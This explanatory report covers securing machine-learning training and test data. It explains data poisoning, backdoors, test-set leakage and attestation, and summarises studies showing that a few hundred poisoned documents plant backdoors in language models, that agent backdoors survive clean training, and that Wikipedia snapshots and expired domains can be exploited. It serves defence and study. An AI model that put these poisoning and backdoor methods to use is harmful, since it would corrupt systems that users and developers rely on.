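# Securing training and test data for machine-learning models

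## Training data, test data and the claims that rest on them

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns most of its behaviour from examples, called *training data*, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Developers measure how well it works on other examples, the *test data*, which they keep out of training. Securing this data means preventing unauthorised changes, keeping the test data away from the model until the test, and keeping confidential records private. Someone who can change the training data can change what the model does, and slipping test data into training can make a mediocre model look good.

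### How a model learns from examples

A model contains *weights*, numbers that set how strongly each feature of the input influences the output. During training, the model makes a prediction about an example. The training program then computes how far the prediction is from the right answer (the *loss*) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), compares this to choosing lunch for a picky eater. You note the food's temperature and colour, the time of year and what the eater had last, and over many lunches you learn how much each factor counts. Nobody writes out a rule for the model's predictions, so any rule it follows is contained in the weights.

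Developers train large models in stages. In *pretraining*, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A language model typically learns to predict a next or missing word (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026), so the correct answers are already in the text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on smaller, more specific data, such as a collection of radiological images.

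Some of that later training data consists of human ratings of the model's answers. Training adjusts the weights to make the answers that raters preferred more likely. Chaudhuri and colleagues count a rater who deliberately rewards wrong answers among the risks to a model.

### Why some data stays out of training

A good result on the training data is weak evidence that a model works. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* illustrate this with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. On the training data, the regression can never do worse than a baseline that ignores the inputs, even if the data is random noise, because setting its weights to zero makes it identical to the baseline. Some other setting will almost always fit the noise slightly better. A more flexible model can fit the noise more closely,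 which leads to *overfitting*, where a model performs well on the training examples but fails on new ones.

Developers train a model on one part of their data and score it on another. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Each time developers adjust the model in response to a test score, the model becomes less independent of the test data, which weakens the statistical guarantee behind the score.

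Practice has been much looser than that. A published, shared test set is a *benchmark*, which consists of inputs, the desired outputs and a scoring method. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, observes that practitioners put their test sets on the internet, where popular ones draw millions of downloads and evaluations. By Hardt's account, this worked better than it should have. The ranking of models on ImageNet, an image benchmark, carried over well to other datasets, but the absolute scores did not, which is a reason for caution about any percentage quoted on its own.

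Hardt thinks that even the rankings are now at risk. Models train on huge, barely curated crawls of the web, so evaluators do not know what each model has seen. A worse model may rank higher because its training data prepared it better for the test.

### Poisoning, leakage and disclosure

*Data poisoning* is deliberately adding or changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Under the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, an attack counts as poisoning even if the attacker controls only part of the data. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In NIST's example, an image model gives the attacker's chosen label whenever a picture contains a square of white pixels. The model can behave normally on pictures without the square, so an ordinary test set, which contains no white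 squares, does not reveal the backdoor.

"Data leakage" is a more confusing term, because people use it for movements in opposite directions.

In machine learning, leakage usually means *test-set leakage*, in which test examples or their answers reach the model during training or during the test itself. Stoltz and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematics word problems. One question contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model is given only "Jerica is" and completes the sentence exactly, the question was very likely in its training data. Stoltz and colleagues reserve the word *contamination* for cases where the benchmark itself is in the training data, though many writers use it as a synonym for test-set leakage.

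In security, a data leak, or more clearly a *disclosure*, means that confidential records get out. Training data can be stolen or carelessly exposed, as with any database, but a model's output can also reveal it. NIST lists *training data extraction*, where an attacker prompts a generative model until it reproduces its training data, and *membership inference*, where the attacker only works out whether a particular record was in the training set. Even that could be damaging if the records came from a hospital's patient list.

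Test-set leakage and disclosure call for different defences and harm different people. Leakage misleads anyone who relies on the model's score, and it can happen even when all the records are already public. Disclosure harms the people or firms whose records are exposed, though the score may still be accurate. Disclosure can also cause test-set leakage, for example if a thief posts a secret test set online and a developer's next web crawl collects it.

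A few more terms describe the defences:

- *Provenance* is the record of where data came from and what people and programs did to it.
- *Integrity* is the property that nobody has changed the data without authorisation. It does not imply that the data is good. A file that was poisoned before anyone started guarding it can have perfect integrity ever after.
- A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data changes.
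- A *digital signature* is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this content.
- An *attestation* is a signed statement about a model or dataset, with evidence that someone else can check. The party that makes it is the *prover*, and the party that checks it is the *verifier*.

### The argument for guarding data like code

The main argument for protecting datasets as strictly as production systems is an analogy with software:

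1. A model's learned behaviour depends on its data as a program's behaviour depends on its code.
2. Organisations that take security seriously review, log and sign changes to their code.
3. The same organisations often do not do this for changes to their data.
4. So an attacker whom the code controls would stop can get the same result through the data, and the data needs comparable controls.

The dependence on data in step 1 is hard to dispute. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US and allied security agencies, says that models "learn their decision logic from data", so manipulating the data also manipulates that logic. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare training to the "build", the step that turns source code into a finished program, and treat datasets as a new kind of dependency, like the outside libraries a program uses. They also note that an engineer can take a finished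 program apart to see what it does, but nobody can predict a large model's behaviour by reading its weights. This difference strengthens the argument, because if inspecting the product works badly, more depends on controlling what went into it.

For step 2, the white paper describes Google's own rules. More than one person must review and approve a code change before it reaches production, a hardened system must build the software, and a tamper-evident record must identify all the source code used. Many organisations fall short of this, but attacks such as SolarWinds in 2020 have shown the software industry why it matters. In that attack, intruders planted malicious code in the update process of a network product and so reached thousands of companies and the US government.

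Step 3 is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is decent but indirect. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that tools for tracking versions of datasets are immature. A dataset's contents may change through cleaning, copying or extension while its version number stays the same, and some training software lets engineers "sideload" new data into a run already under way. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) covers 100 public datasets, 25 from each of four repositories, and very few of them had documentation more than half complete. Software has the *bill of materials*, a list of a program's ingredients, but according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), no widely adopted equivalent exists for the corpora used to train code-writing models. *SIEVE* (2025) proposes a way to certify code datasets because datasets lack certification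 that a machine can verify.

A company may guard its internal data even if its public repositories are thinly documented. Some of these sources also promote their own remedies. *TAIBOM* (2025), for instance, includes a table in which its own scheme signs and hashes training datasets, while model cards, the usual descriptive documents, offer no integrity check. The most persuasive evidence is probably an admission from Google, which has strong reasons to do better. In 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that the company's data provenance did not yet convey the integrity of the data, and that they were still investigating how to sign datasets. Given this evidence, "often" seems a fair word for step 3.

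### Where the analogy strains

Code review depends on a person reading the change, which is not possible with a whole pretraining corpus. Stoltz and colleagues point out that automated processes collect and vet so much of this data that trainers cannot be entirely sure what is in it, and Chaudhuri and colleagues call human review after every transformation expensive or infeasible. Trainers can still check sources, read samples and run automated screens, but all of these can miss a small number of well-disguised records.

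The other difficulty is that one record's effect is statistical. A reviewer can often point to the line of code that causes a fault. For data, the corresponding idea is *influence*: how much some measurement $m$ of the model, such as its error on a test question, would change if developers removed record $z$ from dataset $D$ and trained again. Writing $\theta(D)$ for the weights that training produces,

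$$\text{Inf}(z) = m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z)).$$

This formula assumes that one dataset yields one model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, start from the fact that it does not. Training begins from random weights and takes the examples in random batches, so two runs on identical data generally give different models. They therefore treat $m(\theta(D))$ as a random quantity and define a record's influence as the difference between two probability distributions, one with the record and one without:

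$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(P_D \,\|\, P_{D \setminus z}\big).$$

Here $P_D$ is the distribution of the measurement over many training runs, and $\Delta$ is the comparison the investigator chooses, such as the shift in the average or the change in spread. Comparing only averages can miss an influential record. In a toy regression task, removing one record moved the average output only modestly but made the output vary far more from run to run.

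This makes a model hard to check. A single odd answer does not identify the record behind it. A verifier also cannot settle whether a supplier used dataset $D$ by retraining on $D$ and comparing the weights, because an honest supplier would usually fail that test too. With ordinary software, a careful team can get the same program, bit for bit, from the same source. Chaudhuri and colleagues say this kind of reproducibility is much harder to achieve in training.

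The analogy between code and data supports some controls much better than others. Hashing, signing and logging work on a file of any size, whatever it contains, and I see no serious objection to applying them to data. Line-by-line review does not carry over, so an organisation that claims to "review" its training data as it reviews code is probably doing something weaker. The cost of retraining is a reason to protect data more. A team that finds a bug in its code can rebuild cheaply, while a team that finds poisoned data after pretraining may have to repeat weeks or months of training.

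### A supplier's three statements

Suppose a supplier offers a model M and signs three statements about it:

- *The training statement*: we trained M on dataset D.
- *The score statement*: M scores 92% on test set T.
- *The clean-data statement*: we used no data known to be compromised.

The last one follows the certification that NSA and its partners urge buyers to consider requiring. Suppose T has 1,000 questions and M answers 920 of them correctly.

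Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor through a few records in D, and the supplier has not noticed. All three of the supplier's statements are still true: it trained M on D, M scores 92% because no question in T contains the trigger, and it knew of no compromised data. Yet the buyer has a model with a backdoor. The clean-data statement is weak because it covers only "known" compromises, so a supplier who never checked the data can sign it honestly. The statement is informative only if the supplier also lists the checks it ran and what they can detect.

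Suppose instead that D is free of poison but includes 500 of T's questions with their answers. M has memorised those and gets all 500 right. It gets 420 (84%) of the 500 it never saw right. The total is still 920, so the score statement is arithmetically true, but it provides no evidence of how M will do on new questions, which is the only thing a buyer wants to learn from it.

Someone could swap a file at several points. If they replace D with another file just before training, the training statement is false, and any checks the supplier ran on D do not apply to the data M learned from. If they replace the model after the test, every statement may be true of M, but the buyer is running a different model.

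| What went wrong | Training statement | Score statement | Clean-data statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in D, supplier unaware | True | True, but uninformative about the trigger | True but empty |
| Poison in D, supplier aware | True | True, but uninformative about the trigger | False |
| Half of T inside D | True | True but empty | True |
| Another file replaced D before training | False | True | Empty: the checks covered D |
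| Another file replaced M after the test | Empty for the buyer | Empty for the buyer | Empty for the buyer |

Hashes help detect swaps by tying the names D, T and M to specific files. Once the supplier includes each file's hash in the signed statements, the buyer can check whether the delivered model is the one described, and an auditor with access to the training run can do the same for D. Hardware that signs a report of what it ran, or a cryptographic proof of the training itself, can provide stronger evidence for the training statement. None of these measures addresses poisoned data or leaked questions, because they don't show whether a file's contents are sound. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which proposes such cryptographic proofs, acknowledges this limit: "Verification of training is hollow without credible claims about the data."

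## Working out who could alter the data, and where

Before a supplier can decide which checks its training data needs, it has to work out who could have altered that data. A *threat model* is a written list, for each point on the data's path, of who can alter the data there, what they would need to know, and what would reveal the change. Fortune (2025) reported that Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of a poisoning experiment at Anthropic, recommends that companies treat data pipelines as manufacturers treat supply chains. The data supply chain for a large language model starts with web pages that strangers control.

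### Public web pages

The owner of a website can put anything on it, and on many sites visitors can write too, in the comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced the real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

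- The page has a comment section. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages and found one on 3.4%.
- The comment is still there after software has reduced the page to plain text, which happened 71.9% of the time.
- The page passes the dataset's filters. Rules about length and repetition let through 28.8% of pages, language filters 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality filter 47.1% of what was left, or 5.5% overall.

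$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%$$

The filters were not designed to detect poison, and they passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments, not much less than the 7.2% of pages with their original comments.

In the experiment Mavroudis worked on, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of getting a document into the final dataset, an attacker would need about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, attempts to get that many in. Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which is easy to do with automated posting.

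The 3.4% is an upper limit, however, because a comment section may not accept comments from strangers. In Graf and colleagues' count of comment platforms, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages (23%) accepted posts without an account. If those were the only usable pages, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise above 800,000. Spam filters on the websites' servers, which a saved page does not show, would reduce the rate further. A commercial developer's crawler and filters may also differ from the open ones, which could raise or lower the rate.

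Placing advertisements on other people's pages did not work as a way to add text to a dataset. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a browser fetches the advertisement only when it runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl does not run them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, most advertisements appeared, but inside frames that browsers isolate from the surrounding page, so their words still did not reach the extracted text. A defender can give this route low priority, at least for text datasets.

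### What planted comments did to a model

An attacker has to get text into the dataset, and that text has to change how the model behaves. To test the second step, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text containing planted claims that one company was better than a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

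| Share of training text that was poison | 1.3-billion model after pretraining | Same model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Pretraining on poisoned data clearly changed the model's behaviour, even when the poison was one part in 100,000. Fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples then removed most of the effect. Smaller models kept more of it: at the highest poison rate, the 65-million-parameter model fell from 18.6 points above its clean counterpart to 7.4. A filter can easily spot planted comments laid out as a conversation, but comments without speaker labels are harder to spot. The unlabelled comments had about as much effect in pretraining, but in the largest model that effect vanished after fine-tuning.

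The 1.3-billion-weight model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so even the lowest poison rate comes to about 520,000 planted tokens, or around 10,000 comments at some 50 tokens each. At the measured survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the final dataset. These results therefore do not show that 250 comments could change a model's opinions. The 250-document result concerned a backdoor with a specific trigger, which is a different goal. It is also unclear how far the fading would continue in commercial models, which are far larger.

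Graf and colleagues suggest looking for planted comments by comparing copies of a page saved at different times and flagging new text written by visitors. Developers could also strip comments before training, but they would lose a lot of ordinary human conversation.

### Crawlers and their timetable

A website can recognise a crawler and send it pages that no human visitor sees. The site owner only needs to know how the crawler identifies itself. *Tarpits*, for example, waste a crawler's time by sending it an endless maze of generated pages. Fetching a sample of pages again, from an ordinary browser on another network, would expose many of these substitutions.

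An attacker can also exploit knowing when a crawler will arrive, as *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed for Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia because it forbids crawling the live site. In 2022 the snapshots of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and articles were copied in a fixed order at a steady pace. The researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. An edit made just before then enters the snapshot and stays there even if a moderator reverts it on the live site ten minutes later.

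Carlini and colleagues estimated from past reversion times that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves. The attack would have required no purchase, only accounts and good timing, but bans and editing limits would probably have stopped anyone from reaching those percentages.

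The paper proposes copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct them. It estimates that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Even without such a change, a developer can compare a snapshot with the article's later history and drop edits that moderators reverted.

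### Dataset hosts and lists of addresses

Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures, perhaps years after the maintainer published the list. By then, an address may no longer hold the picture the maintainer checked. Domain names are leased, so if an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve a different picture under the old caption.

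Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets, LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, for $60. They bought expired domains from ten datasets, served no images, and counted over 800 dataset downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of trials. They searched for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

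More has been done to fix this weakness than the other. Six datasets now publish hashes of their images, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool, though users have to turn it on. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still came without hashes. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that hash checks also discard harmless images that a site has merely re-encoded. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), DataComp CommonPool, a later dataset, still distributes addresses rather than images.

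An attacker could also alter the download tool. It made about three quarters of the requests to the domains that Carlini and colleagues bought, so someone who altered it could reach most users without changing a web page. The proposed defences assume that whoever runs the tool is honest and that no insider has altered the list.

Uploading to a site that hosts complete datasets may require little more than an account. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether AI research agents would rely on altered datasets. The researchers opened new accounts on data platforms under pseudonyms but kept the altered data off the public internet.

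The stated origin of a hosted dataset is weak evidence too. *DIPBox* (2026) screened more than 74 brain-tumour datasets on Hugging Face, a large hosting site, and found exact duplicate samples across datasets that were not described as derived from others. Someone who combines several such datasets may think they have independent sources when they have copies of one. Comparing the files reveals the overlap but not which copy came first.

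### Labels, ratings and generated text

Researchers have measured the web end of the path better than what follows, so the rest of the map relies more on reasoning.

Labelling contractors write the answers a model learns from. A dishonest worker can corrupt those answers using only the labelling instructions that come with the job, and can hide a consistent error among thousands of honest labels. Developers can give the same item to several workers and mix in items whose answers they already know. Neither check helps much against a manager at the contractor who can edit the finished file, so developers should also recheck a sample after delivery.

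Anyone with an account can submit feedback. An attacker has to guess whether the developer trains on ratings and how much weight each one gets, so it is harder to control the effect of a poisoned rating than of a poisoned label. Bursts of similar ratings from new accounts would be the obvious sign of an attack. It is fairly well established that poisoning can work at this stage. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which poisoned data affected both instruction fine-tuning and training on human ratings.

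Developers also train on text that other models have written or rewritten. Whoever wrote the source text, or controls the other model, can influence the result. To test whether rewriting removes poison, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a backdoor's trigger in 6.7%, but false claims in ordinary prose survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a decent filter for strange strings, but developers shouldn't rely on it to remove false claims. It also changes the wording an investigator would search for, so developers should keep the original text.

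### Internal storage and the training job

Once the data is inside the organisation, fewer people can write to it, but each can change more of it. A storage administrator, a data engineer or an intruder with either one's password can change thousands of records at once. They need to know which files the training job reads, which most of the engineering team knows. Access logs would reveal the change if the person who made it cannot edit them. Comparing the data with a fingerprint taken earlier and stored elsewhere would also reveal it.

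Engineers can change what the model learns through the training job, even if every stored file is intact. They choose which files to load, how often to repeat each one and which filters to apply. Chaudhuri and colleagues noted that some training software also lets them add data during a run. Having a second person approve the settings, and logging what the job actually read, would make such changes visible.

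The job also runs software from outside. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) studied services that keep trusting a domain name after it has expired, including Maven Central, a repository of software packages. It found modified resources there but lacked the data to confirm an attack. The expired-domain problem therefore applies to code as well as pictures, and a malicious package could alter the data in memory without changing the stored files.

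### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly and for a cause. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages that lead crawlers to code with deliberate errors. Its stated aim, which Futurism quoted from the project's website, is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." A member said that regulation could not stop a technology already available worldwide, so only "weapons" were left. Red Hot Cyber traces the idea to Anthropic's research of October 2025. Five people are reportedly behind the project, including some employees of major AI companies. If some members do work at these companies, at least some attackers know the defenders' systems from the inside.

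Artists have narrower aims. Glaze and Nightshade, both from a University of Chicago team led by Ben Zhao, alter an image in ways people barely see. Glaze makes a model misread an artist's style so that the model cannot imitate it. Nightshade teaches the model false associations, so that a request for a cow might produce a handbag. The French article *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime* puts their combined downloads at nearly nine million and reports artists' objection that companies worth hundreds of billions train on their work, often without asking or paying. After the image model Stable Diffusion came out, some users of the art site ArtStation tried to taint future training data without any such tool, by uploading pictures that read "NoAI".

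Tanner, Vered and Cadman (2026), in *Is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, defend these actions on philosophical grounds. In an excerpt on SoylentNews, they compare poisoning with sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. They argue that breaking the law can be justified in response to legal practices that cause serious injustice, but acknowledge that poisoning may be a crime under US or UK computer-misuse law. They also cite Rosa Parks, but she broke the rule in public, while poisoning works best when nobody notices it, which weakens the comparison.

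Critics doubt that poisoning AI data is ethical or effective. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of harm to people who merely rely on AI, and notes that companies filter their data. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that manipulating models is often easy but finds it hard to describe this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

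Zhang and colleagues examined what these campaigns have achieved by following the output of Poison Fountain and two tarpits. Common Crawl contained 564 distinct documents from three of their addresses, and one tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. Of the code samples from Poison Fountain, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a public set of code filters, compared with 95.0% of real code. Public filters evidently check the form of code much more than its correctness.

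This is good evidence that poison gets into data, but it does not show harm to any deployed model. The total of 564 does not put the campaign past the 250-document mark, because those 250 documents all taught the same trigger, while these contain a mix of unrelated pages and faults. In the laboratory, fewer than 100 images altered with Nightshade, a tool for artists, can corrupt a model's response to a particular prompt. Zhang and colleagues also cite later work in which such protections weakened when trainers adapted or simply enlarged the images.

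The most famous apparent success of data poisoning probably worked through live search rather than training. In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search feature told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) attributes this to a coordinated campaign on a Reddit forum with 46,000 followers, which Reddit left alone as satire. The answer cited web pages, according to reports collected in the AI Incident Database, which suggests that the system retrieved the story when it answered. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer whose invented hot-dog-eating championship appeared in chatbots' answers within 24 hours, which is also much too fast for pretraining. Deleting the page can correct an answer based on search, but it does not change a model that has already learned the falsehood.

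### A threat table for a hospital

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an existing language model on 50,000 of its own patient records to draft discharge summaries. A contractor corrects sample drafts, and doctors rate the model's drafts in daily use. Some of the records contain notes that another AI tool wrote.

| Entry point | Who can write | What they need to know | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|
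| Web text behind the original model | Website owners, commenters | Which pages crawlers save | Little that the hospital can see; it must ask the supplier |
| Patient records | Clinicians, clerks | Which records the hospital will train on | Conflicts with prescriptions and laboratory results |
| AI-written notes | The tool's supplier | That the notes stay in the record | Labelling such notes and checking a sample against the doctor's own |
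| Corrected drafts | The contractor's staff | The correction instructions | A second reader, drafts with known errors |
| Doctors' ratings | Anyone with a staff login | That ratings feed later training | Ratings far out of line with colleagues' |
| Stored training files | Administrators, data engineers, intruders using their passwords | Which files the job reads | Protected access logs, comparison with earlier fingerprints |
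| Training job | Engineers, authors of outside software | The job's settings or packages | A second approval, a log of the files read |

The hospital should probably start with the stored training files, because a data engineer can alter every mention of a drug there in an afternoon. A clerk has to falsify records one at a time, and colleagues may read them. TechRadar suggests that hospitals are attractive targets because they have narrow datasets and fewer security checks. It cites no incident, but the concern is reasonable, since 500 altered records would be 1% of this hospital's training set.

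## Estimating how much altered data changes a model

The hospital's 500 altered records make up 1% of its training set. For a simple backdoor, the number of altered records is a better measure of the danger than the percentage, because in experiments so far, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows when the developer adds clean data. The percentage does matter for general damage to a model's quality. It also appears to matter for some stranger effects, in which a model learns things that none of its training examples contain, though the evidence for this is thinner.

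### Simple backdoors

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

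The poisoned documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Success was measured by *perplexity*, a score that is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. An attack counted as successful if the perplexity of the model's output was more than 50 points higher with the trigger than without it. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

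The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

The altered documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the largest model had needed the same percentage as the smallest, it would have taken about 5,400 altered documents.

"Near-constant" is a fair description of the number of poisoned documents needed across model sizes, though testing only three counts gives a coarse measurement. The true threshold for each size lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so it could be up to two and a half times higher for the largest model than for the smallest without the difference appearing in these results. A difference that large looks unlikely, because the backdoor also took hold at similar points in training across sizes, after the models had seen similar numbers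 of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues then tried to make Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were in the same *batch*, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

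Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, so that it would answer harmful requests if they came with a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Their fitted formula for the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of trials in which the model shows the planted behaviour, is

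$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. For success to stay the same, $0.86^{\beta} \ln n$ has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies $\ln n$ by 5/3, and about 3.4 extra poisoned examples offset that. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the general flatness deserves more trust than the exact numbers.

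They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, to switch to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. If those numbers carried over to the hospital, an attacker would need to alter fewer than 0.2% of its 50,000 records.

The required count does depend on how the developer trains. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, a sixteenfold cut in the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment, raised the number of altered examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A hundredfold increase in clean data changed the number far less. Because theRequired count depends so little on the amount of clean data, a rule such as "we accept up to 0.1% unverified data" offers little protection against backdoors. In a corpus of a billion documents, it would admit a million unverified ones,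 4,000 times the number that worked in these experiments.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Training usually continues after a model has been exposed to poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

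Corrective training worked faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. With 100 or more such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a larger set brought it almost to zero in Pythia. This is encouraging, but the corrective examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a defender who doesn't know that a backdoor exists would not know which examples to use.

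Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple behaviours, did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic later training, and tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable pretraining test on a larger model. The leading commercial models are much larger, so applying the 250-document figure to them is an extrapolation.

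### A more complex behaviour

Research has progressed further on complexity than on size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in *agents*, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then turned each model into an agent using only clean data, which consisted of example tasks, then preferences between answers, then rewards for completed tasks.

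They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user might type in an ordinary request. The other was a string of unusual characters hidden in text the agent reads. The table shows how often the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Unusual characters |
|---|---|---|
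| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

So clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor that entered during pretraining. Ordinary testing would not have revealed it either. The poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of command-line tasks. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

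Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, but all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results can't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. The number was also very large, since 0.1% of this corpus is about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the unusual characters as the trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents it did so on 0.8%, so noise probably accounts for much of the difference.

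Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, yet they barely worked here. The later training and the measure of success also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to cite 250 documents as the number needed for any backdoor.

In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the planted product preferences faded more in the larger models, so a larger model does not always retain more of what an attacker plants.

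### General damage and the quadratic rule

An attacker or a careless supplier may also make a model worse at everything. In this case, the share of the data that is poisoned matters, and a very small example shows how.

Suppose a "model" consists of one number, $\theta$, an estimate of the average of some data. Training chooses the $\theta$ with the smallest average squared distance from the examples. The clean examples $x$ average 0. A share $\varepsilon$ of the data is poison, and every poisoned example has the value $v$. Training then minimises

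$$L(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta - x)^2\big] + \varepsilon\,(\theta - v)^2.$$

Setting the slope of $L$ to zero gives $\theta = \varepsilon v$. On clean data, the average squared error of an estimate $\theta$ exceeds the best possible error by $\theta^2$, so the damage is

$$\Delta = \varepsilon^2 v^2.$$

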